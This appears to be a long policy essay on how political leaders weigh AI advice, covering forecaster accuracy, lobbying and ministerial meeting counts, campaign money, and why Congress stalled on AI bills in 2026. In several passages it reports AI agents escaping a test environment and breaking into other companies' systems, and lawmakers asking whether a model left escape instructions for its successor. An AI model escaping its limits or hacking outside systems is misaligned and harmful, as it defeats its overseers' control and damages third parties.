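Todd is open about the forecasts he got wrong, which makes the exercise more believable. But he chose which forecasts to score, and they all cover one period when AI progressed unusually fast. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate in such a period.

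Other forecasters did better than Todd's title suggests. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The survey's largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where AI did 20 percentage points better than expected. Superforecasters don't always predict the slowest progress either. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they expect AI to outdo them at forecasting by 2028, while the median expert says 2030, though it is too early to score either forecast.

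The last row of the table matters most to a leader. Many of the forecasters who badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability were right that the economy would carry on much as before. In the biology trial, forecasters expected AI to help novices far more than it did. It seems easy to underestimate what a model can do and overestimate what people will soon do with it, though one trial and one scoring exercise can't establish that as a rule.

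I would therefore trust AI researchers and company leaders more on what models will be able to do next year, while allowing for delays when a company gives a date. But their record on capabilities is no reason to accept their forecasts of growth or unemployment. Economists have been right so far about the direction of both, but only over 18 months, and their forecasts have not yet been tested against the models that worry those who disagree with them.

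### Complaints on both sides

Technologists complain, with some justification, that social scientists study outdated AI. Liu and colleagues released their results about ten months after the autumn term ended, and Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out. A company may have stopped selling a model by the time a careful study of it reaches a minister.

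Researchers can work faster than this. *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. It adds new models as companies release them, and it found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. In its trial in Sierra Leone, Google let classes switch to the new Gemini partway through, and it published the results about five months after the trial ended. Because of the switch, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from each model.

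A study that tested an old model can still be useful. If the trial failed because students didn't open the program, the finding may hold for years, but a better model may reverse the result if the trial failed because the model gave wrong answers. An official who reads an old study should ask why the trial failed.

Social scientists complain that technologists see what a model can do and assume society will quickly change in response. Moll and Imas think AI insiders extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. Chan and colleagues' evidence does come largely from AI companies, where programmers can test whether code works within minutes. A hospital or a town council takes much longer to find out whether a change was a good idea, and may never agree on the answer.

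Technologists can reply that AI companies are early adopters, so other offices may later look like theirs, and that comparisons with electricity or broadband will mislead if AI improves itself. Both replies are reasonable, but neither establishes when a hospital will adopt AI.

People in the same profession take different sides in this dispute. Korinek, for example, is an economist who expects rapid change. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Gans argue over seven questions about AI. Acemoglu's first was whether companies are building superintelligence or a "distorted intelligence" that pursues goals without the broader judgement people expect of an intelligent being. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two camps still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to agree,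 and suggests that they begin with different beliefs about how the world changes. A minister who hears one economist and one engineer may mistake two personal outlooks for the views of two professions.

Diane Coyle, the economist who wrote the Bennett School article, argues that economists studying AI mostly measure how much more people could produce and rarely ask what the extra output is for. Growth depends on meeting people's needs, so a health minister might learn more by asking which patients are waiting and why.

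### Joining the two kinds of advice

Officials get more useful answers when they commission research before they make a decision. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland planned to offer its assistant to all 40,000 students, but its provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked Liu to study it first. Rice also co-authored the study's paper, which is uncomfortably close for an official whose university built the tool, but the team published an embarrassing result that critics such as Bartanen could then examine. Although the assistant's effect on grades is doubtful, the university learned before the launch that hardly anyone used it.

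The Sierra Leone trial separated the roles more clearly. Google ran it with a partner organisation, Fab AI, and with support from the education ministry, according to *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). Another organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Google still designed the trial and analysed the results, so a ministry that can afford it should have its own statistician repeat the analysis.

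Hong and colleagues, like AISI, needed models without their usual safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers got each new model when it came out. If social scientists got models when government testers do, they could run a small trial before the launch and have early results when ministers first ask about the model.

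A government testing institute is a natural place for social scientists to work with technologists. The British government's original plan for what is now the AI Security Institute included evaluating effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities. A psychologist or economist who works alongside the testers can learn about a new ability months before it appears in an academic journal.

Central banks already employ many economists, and the meeting with Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve shows that outside economists can reach senior officials too. Such meetings would be more useful if an AI researcher also attended, since the economists know how firms have behaved so far and the researcher has a better idea of what firms will be able to buy next year. The *International AI Safety Report* combines social science and AI expertise in writing. Its senior advisers include Acemoglu, the sociologist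 Alondra Nelson and the political scientist Helen Margetts, as well as computer scientists such as Hinton, and it uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

That institute also runs the panel that Todd joined, which asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters the same questions. The panel's main advantage is that everyone commits to a number before the answer is known. Moll has similarly bet in public that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The terms are clear, but Moll would win even if growth reached 12%, which would strongly support the other side's view.

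Each January, a finance ministry could ask five economists and five AI researchers for shorter-term forecasts: what share of firms will use AI daily by December, how many graduates accounting firms will hire, and how fast productivity will grow. The following year, it could publish their scores and give more weight to those who had done well on that kind of question. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide spending between staff and computing power. Economists could then estimate *r* from better data, and a treasury might learn that the pace was changing before the change showed up in GDP.

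## Who is advising leaders, and what interests do they have?

Ministers can score experts' forecasts, but only if they hear from those experts. In Britain, official records show that AI companies and their investors get far more of ministers' time than anyone else who wants to discuss AI. In the United States, AI companies also spend heavily on lobbying and elections. Campaigners and philanthropists have interests too, which the public sometimes knows less about.

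### Who meets British ministers

The British government publishes lists of the outside people and organisations its ministers meet. For their evaluation of ControlAI, lgonza and a co-author searched the lists for October 2024 to December 2025 and the official register of consultant lobbyists. They found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters. Of these, 314 were at DSIT, the technology department, or about five a week. They calculated that the department heard 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry voices together had 28.

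The evaluators, whose group works with ControlAI, used these figures to show that the campaign faces a much richer opponent. They found only about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI, but acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like. Companies concentrate on ministers, while ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, the MPs and peers who hold no government post. MPs don't have to disclose their meetings, so the official lists include neither ControlAI's 160 or more briefings nor any meetings between companies and backbenchers.

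The figures are also not quite consistent. With 28 other voices, a ratio of 8.7 to 1 would mean about 244 industry voices, well short of 314. The evaluators presumably counted voices and meetings differently.

The official lists support the general picture but suggest a smaller imbalance, at least for one minister. In the list that DSIT (2026) published for the last quarter of 2025, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has at least 50 entries about AI for October and November. Of these, 38 involve companies, investors and business groups, and seven involve universities, research institutes and non-profits. The other five name individuals without giving an employer. Depending on where those five belong, there are about three to six industry entries for each entry from outside industry.

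Any such count also depends on how officials record meetings. When the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, discussed the Budget with businesses on 26 November, officials recorded it in ten entries, with the software company Sage appearing twice. They used a single entry for her discussion of AI skills with about a dozen organisations the next day.

Other researchers have counted different things and found a similar pattern. They include two news sites, Democracy for Sale (*Revealed*) and Tech.eu (*UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon*, 2025), and two anti-corruption groups, Transparency International UK (*AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022*, 2026) and Spotlight on Corruption (*Zoned Out*, 2026).

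| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy for Sale | Ministers' meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, July–December 2024 | 90 |
| Tech.eu | Meetings between Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and seven US technology companies, January–March 2025 | 15, up from ten the quarter before |
| Transparency International UK | AI lobbying of UK and Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament, 2025 | Almost 500, up from 42 in 2022 |
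| Spotlight on Corruption | Share of ministers' meetings on data centres that were with business, July 2024–June 2026 | 84% |

Part of the rise since 2022 may have occurred because AI now comes up in meetings that would have happened anyway. Narayan's list includes a broadcaster and an engineering firm that came to discuss how they use AI.

The Scottish records are more informative than the lists of UK ministers' meetings because they show what people asked for. Of 103 meetings about AI since 2022, 63% promoted wider use of AI or more infrastructure for it, and 9% dealt with its risks. In the UK lists, about a third of Narayan's 50 entries give the purpose as discussing the AI "ecosystem", a term that could cover almost any topic.

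Democracy for Sale used freedom of information requests to find out what happened at some of the meetings. In July 2024, less than three weeks after the general election, Kyle met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. That was a sensible thing to ask of a leading AI scientist, but the legislation might cover his company. The documents don't show whether Kyle asked anyone outside the industry to check the same work.

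Some contacts never appear on the lists. Ministers need not report WhatsApp messages or impromptu phone calls, and Transparency International UK cites a Guardian report that a prime minister's business aide held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies. Special advisers, the political aides who often shape a minister's decisions, don't have to declare meetings with lobbyists. For July to September 2025, DSIT (2025) reported only on its special advisers' meetings with senior media figures, of which there were none.

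### Lobbying and campaign money in the United States

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it on AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to Transformer. The two AI companies' spending is growing quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.97 million between April and June, more than twice as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI spent $1.2 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $1.25 million.

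POGO, a watchdog group, put the three companies' combined spending for July to September at about $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter. Stan's figures add up to only $4.4 million, so the two counts must have included different payments, but both show a steep rise.

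Much more money goes into elections. A super PAC is a campaign fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of that money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

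The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supported New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after the governor softened it. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, would accept a federal law that overrides state laws if it were comprehensive enough.

The networks still fought over Alex Bores, the state legislator who helped write the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $21.3 million for or against him in one Democratic primary. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation.

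High win rates can overstate what this money achieves. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs raise their success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. The industry's largest outlay on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina, who lost. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

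Campaign spending may affect whose advice legislators take. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. A state legislator who has watched a network spend $8 million against the co-author of an AI law may take that network's experts more seriously than their evidence deserves. Nobody has measured this effect, and November's election results have probably weakened it.

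### Hearing from companies without depending on them

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that new rules would affect. These companies can offer pay and shares that no legislature could match. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts, but its revenue clearly biases its views on rules for selling chips.

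Ministers can't learn much about unreleased models except from the companies developing them. When critics said Peter Kyle was too close to the industry, he replied that meeting technology companies was how to "deliver value for the public", according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back*. His department made "no apologies" for the meetings. A minister who wants to attract data centres or know what a new model will cost has to talk to the people who build them.

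A dispute between Anthropic and a House of Commons committee shows how dependent officials can become. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI, examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI research tools probably caused most of the acceleration. This is some of the best evidence on whether AI will improve itself, but the public version of METR's report leaves out material that Anthropic considers commercially sensitive.

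The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the full report. Pip White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the missing details could help other developers make faster progress. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

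Both have a point. Publishing how to speed up AI research could make the problem worse, but a committee can read a document without publishing it. Anthropic has also turned down other requests. *Anthropic skips Australian senate AI inquiry* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in Australia. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that it had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing.

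Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues for limiting the industry's influence. The centre, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 elections. It argues that spending on this scale drowns out academics, independent experts and the public. Transparency International UK says that ministers who hear mostly from people who gain from AI are likely to get a skewed idea of its risks. Officials can still question companies closely about their models without giving special weight to the companies' views on employment or schools.

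Advisers sometimes move between government and AI companies, which makes it harder to know whose interests they have in mind. Spotlight on Corruption found that AI companies had hired 38 British ministers and senior civil servants in two years. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance*.

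The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told the committee that officials had known about the appointment since 31 July and had agreed in August that Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September, and four days later Clifford decided to resign from ARIA. Excusing one person from a few decisions can work on a planning board, but it is harder at an agency where so many decisions involve AI. The public also could not question the arrangement until it was already in place.

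### Who pays the campaigners and the fellows?

AI safety advocates, like industry lobbyists, can have funders with a stake in the rules. Public First Action, for example, had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to CNBC. A quarter of it came from Anthropic, which gave another $20 million in late July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go towards elections. That restriction is real, but money for public education also frees more of the other donors' money for campaigning.

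Public First Action doesn't name its donors, and the public knows about Anthropic's gifts because Anthropic disclosed them. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the rival network, Leading the Future, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this breaks the disclosure rules. A legislator who hears from both networks can't fully trace the money behind either.

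Fellowships also raise questions about advisers' interests, though less obviously. Outside funders usually pay the technologists who spend a year in a congressional office, and critics say the programmes too often have links to the technology industry, as Transformer reports. The concern is reasonable, because a fellow who hopes to work for a funder or its allies afterwards may avoid annoying them without being asked to. The Foundation for American Innovation also helps run a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, and they are unlikely to meet many of the companies' critics there.

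The programmes' defenders say Congress needs outside expertise. Hammond says congressional aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has told them nothing more. Members would probably have to vote on several AI bills before Congress hired its own experts. Kevin Kosar sees a further benefit if privately funded fellowships persuade technical people to stay in government.

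A fellow's funding doesn't show that their advice is wrong. A member of Congress could find out more by asking who pays the fellow, whether the funder helped choose the office, and whether the fellow has ever advised against something the funder wanted. Members should also ask these questions of ControlAI, Stanford and Nvidia's lobbyists.

### Are the companies' warnings sincere?

In September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development after both companies reported that their models had hacked into outside organisations. Courts tend to find statements more credible when they harm the speaker, and these admissions seem to be an example. But a warning that AI is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and new rules may hurt a company's smaller rivals more than the company itself.

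Lawmakers were divided, and not only along party lines. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) collected their reactions. Congressman Troy Downing, a Republican and former research scientist, saw "a false sense of urgency" and pointed out that any of these executives could stop the work at their own company. Brad Knott, another Republican, distrusted large businesses that want "to leverage big government to suppress competition". President Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity "a HOAX".

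Jay Obernolte, who leads the House's work on AI, took the warnings much more seriously. He said "the sooner we can act, the better", and feared a "Chernobyl moment". Mike Lawler, another Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed a bill on rogue AI agents. It would direct the government's standards agency to help organisations identify and monitor every agent on their networks and cut off its access. Prior quotes only one Democrat, Gottheimer, so these reactions can't show how the two parties differ.

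The obvious answer to Downing's objection is that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. That is a good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, but it doesn't explain why a worried company couldn't do more on its own in the meantime. According to Pip White's letter, Anthropic has begun voluntary steps towards the principles that Amodei wants in law, which include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves.

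The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of a company's motives than the tone of its warning. An expensive licence would favour large companies, because a start-up would have to pay as much as Anthropic. A speed limit on self-improvement would restrict the leading companies more than others, since they are the ones doing it, though it might also protect them from being overtaken. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". That is true of only some rules, so legislators have to look at each proposal.

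A company may have more than one motive. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for slower development in the same year that the company's president was among the largest donors to a network that supports light regulation.

Legislators can sometimes judge advice without weighing the adviser's motives. Onwurah's letter describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face can confirm whether its systems were attacked, whatever OpenAI hoped to gain by admitting it. The Lawler–Gottheimer bill would make sense even if agents were merely unreliable. A forecast that AI may end humanity is much harder to check, so the speaker's identity and interests matter more.

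When asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, Congressman Ralph Norman said, "It's too complex a subject. You've got to understand it." A legislator in his position can't easily judge the warning or the people who dismiss it.

### Senator Sanders and the Chinese scientists

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, held a public discussion at the Capitol on whether AI threatens human survival. He spoke with Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Zeng Yi, who runs an institute for AI safety in Beijing, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, also joined by video (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026).

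All four agreed that Geoffrey Hinton was not exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. Tegmark thought the risk of civilisation collapsing was probably a lot higher. Zeng said today's systems are already dangerous because people overestimate how much the systems understand. Xue called the idea of an AI race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative" and said both have an interest in safety research.

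The report mentions no objections to the guests, but an American legislator could easily find some. Xue holds a post in China's AI governance system, and the Chinese government, which wants fewer American restrictions, might benefit if talk of a race ended. A senator with this concern may ignore everything Xue says, including what American scientists also believe. Sanders presumably saw the same facts as an advantage, because agreement between rivals is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda.

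Scientific knowledge can't settle that disagreement, because both senators might accept that Xue knows his subject and still differ on whether he is free to say what he thinks. How much to rely on him also depends on the question. He is a good source on what Chinese officials say about AI risk, but it would be unwise to rely on him alone to judge how China would behave under a treaty. The same considerations apply to an Nvidia executive who says that chip exports to China are harmless.

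I think the panel's unanimity is a bigger problem than its members' nationalities. A viewer would have learned that two Chinese scientists share the fears of two Western ones, but not that other serious researchers consider those fears overblown. Sanders was open about wanting to raise the alarm. Adding one sceptic would have improved the discussion for an undecided senator more than adding a fifth worried expert.

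### Four remedies

Fuller disclosure is the easiest improvement. Spotlight on Corruption wants detailed monthly data on meetings with AI companies, especially those that special advisers hold, and Transparency International UK wants both governments to close the loopholes for messages and calls. The same rule should cover campaigners who brief MPs. But disclosure only lets outsiders see an imbalance. Kyle's critics could see his published meetings but could not change whom he met.

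Lawmakers can also tell each other what they hear from lobbyists. Nine Democratic state legislators do this in a private group chat, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*. Bores started it because lobbyists were going from state to state and "sometimes saying different things to different people". It is hard for a company to do that to legislators who talk every day. But the group has no Republican members, so it can't see what lobbyists tell the other party, and its members may reinforce each other's mistakes.

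Mixed panels directly address the imbalance in who advises leaders. If a minister meets OpenAI about a new model, someone who has tested the model independently could join for the last 20 minutes. This would be awkward when the company is sharing confidential information, and someone would have to decide who counts as independent. A panel with equal numbers on each side can also make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one, so the chair should say roughly how many experts in the field hold each view.

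Advisers paid with public money don't need a company's or a donor's approval. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it could compete for staff, as Transformer notes. Supporters of a new technology office for the US Congress asked for $6 million a year. Three companies spent more than that on lobbying in three months, according to POGO. But public employees can still be biased. DSIT defended its meetings partly by citing £44 billion of AI investment. An official whose department takes credit for that investment may hesitate to tell the minister that a large investor's product is unsafe.

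A briefing note could record dissent in three or four lines, naming the people consulted, who pays them, and the strongest disagreement among them. If Hassabis checks a draft policy, the minister should also see the name of a reader who owns no Google shares, and what that reader would change. The same practice can apply to confidential evidence. If Anthropic gives Byrne's committee the full METR report, the committee's members could tell the public whether they agree that the unpublished pages support METR's conclusions, and name any who disagree.

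## Why does political attention to AI rise and then lapse?

Legislators may be busy with other issues by the time expert advice could affect a vote. In the second week of September 2026, dozens of members of the US Congress called for urgent action on AI. By the end of the month the main bipartisan talks had stopped, and by early December Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The election calendar explains part of the delay, but the choices of party leaders and a real disagreement about who should enforce the rules explain at least as much.

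### From a break-in to a resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions to answer by 24 August (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but that depended on Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican.

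Twenty representatives wrote to Johnson asking for open hearings. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, quotes a staffer saying that such requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". On 4 September Irwin found no committee preparing a hearing.

Four days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, warned on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, then called for action. Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.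 Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI about the July incident, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

Oddly, one employee's resignation got a bigger response than the break-in. Coxon's claim was simpler and more frightening, and his timing may also have mattered. OpenAI's disclosure came just before the summer recess, while Coxon posted six days before the Senate was due back.

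### An hour with three experts

Sanders invited fellow senators to a private briefing on 16 September, from 4 to 5 p.m. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the July incident. If each spoke for ten minutes, senators had half an hour for questions.

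Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak at the briefing. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023, where executives were prominent, and says the three speakers had no direct stake in how Congress wrote the rules. They had no commercial stake, but Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has argued for more caution for years, and Cotra had written that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Cotra was still an excellent choice, because she could tell senators what the agents had done without relying on OpenAI's account.

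The briefing went ahead, but no published list seems to name the senators who came. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, calls it bipartisan and reports Tegmark's view that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. Tegmark was one of the speakers, so he is not a neutral judge. It would be most useful to know whether Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, or John Thune, the majority leader, heard Cotra, because both senators were negotiating an AI bill at the time.

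The briefing also had no obvious effect. The next day 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026), but the briefing was for senators. A week later Sanders and his allies unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Sanders had announced the ban at the start of the month, so the briefing can't have given him the idea. It may have changed what some senators thought, but nobody outside the room can tell.

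### The talks stop and the White House acts

The bill with the best chance came from Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it within a week, and that her sources saw no other viable bill before 2027. Four days later, Gold and Wu (2026) still thought the talks could advance that week, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January.

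The three senators had been close to agreement before. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* relays a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. Anthropic wanted the law to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to use injunctions (orders to stop an activity). If Punchbowl's sources were right, everyone in the talks accepted that there should be a law but got stuck on how to enforce it.

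Later on 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists its voluntary commitments: internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes the text as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

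Johnson had lunch with the executives that day. Afterwards he praised the industry's statement of principles and said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to any legislation. The statement therefore gave him something to cite instead of a bill. It didn't cause the Senate talks to fail, because Semafor had reported the standstill before dawn.

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which allows a bill to pass immediately if no senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

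Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any national law to deal with the growing number of different state laws. Senators had little chance to debate these serious objections.

### After the election

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Democrats put forward many competing proposals in October for the following year, and that some feared Republicans would push through their own bill in the lame-duck session. That hasn't happened. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, will control them from January, and nominated Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker later in November by 251 votes to 11 (Mesa, 2026, *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*).

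When Congress finally held prominent hearings connected with AI, in the first week of December, a scandal over Nvidia chips diverted to China took up much of the time. Members questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about it. Rep. Shontel Brown's *Brown in AI Hearing* (2026) records that at a separate House hearing on AI, one subcommittee's vice ranking member asked about the president's involvement in the affair and called for stronger oversight and cybersecurity. Chip smuggling is a proper subject for Congress, but a member could follow the scandal without learning anything about whether developers can control their models.

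A few offices had meanwhile kept writing bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were available on 4 December. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What sets it apart | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
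| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before each release | Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government staff working inside the companies | Officials could limit how fast a developer's models improve | Two Democrats and a Republican |

None of the bills has passed, and Johnson's party controls the House until January. But work on AI continued in Congress. In September members made statements and promised bills, and by December three offices had detailed texts that other members could read and criticise. Coxon's post may have helped to start that work, but it took months, and most of it happened out of public view.

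### Which obstacles does the evidence support?

The calendar is the easiest obstacle to document. In early September, Irwin counted about eight working weeks left in 2026 for the Senate and six for the House. Only three of the Senate's weeks and one of the House's fell before the election. Members also had to deal with a large budget bill, the war with Iran and their own campaigns.

But House Republican leaders had partly made that calendar themselves. They had just removed two weeks from it so that members could campaign, and Johnson used the one remaining week for a bill on data centres. More days in session would not have settled the argument between Warner and Cruz either, because the Senate was sitting when Cruz objected and the two disagreed about who should hold power over AI companies.

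Party leaders' priorities are therefore the best-supported explanation for what happened in the House, because the Speaker decides what members vote on. To act, Republican leaders would also have had to contradict their president, who in mid-September was blaming worries about AI on a "SICK conspiracy".

Voters gave Democrats little reason to campaign on AI. Polls cited in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, yet AI ranked only 22nd among the issues that mattered most to voters. People can be frightened of something and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries. Democrats continued to campaign mainly on affordability.

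Some Democrats had their own reason to wait, since a party that expects to win an election can hope to write a stronger law afterwards. Joe Morelle told Solender that AI should be a top priority "in the next Congress". Greg Landsman called regulating it "so straightforward" compared with cutting the deficit, though the Senate talks suggest otherwise.

The evidence on staff and time comes mostly from what politicians' offices say about themselves. García Martínez considers the limited capacity of British parliamentarians' offices the main limit on her work with them. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Staff often told her they wanted to learn more about AI but had no time.

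Legislators who say they have no time may just be ending a conversation politely. But Schiff and Schiff's email trial provides some independent evidence that time is short, because better-staffed legislatures responded much more. A shortage of staff probably explains why so few members understood AI before September, but not why Congress failed to vote, since members produced several proposals within days of Coxon's post.

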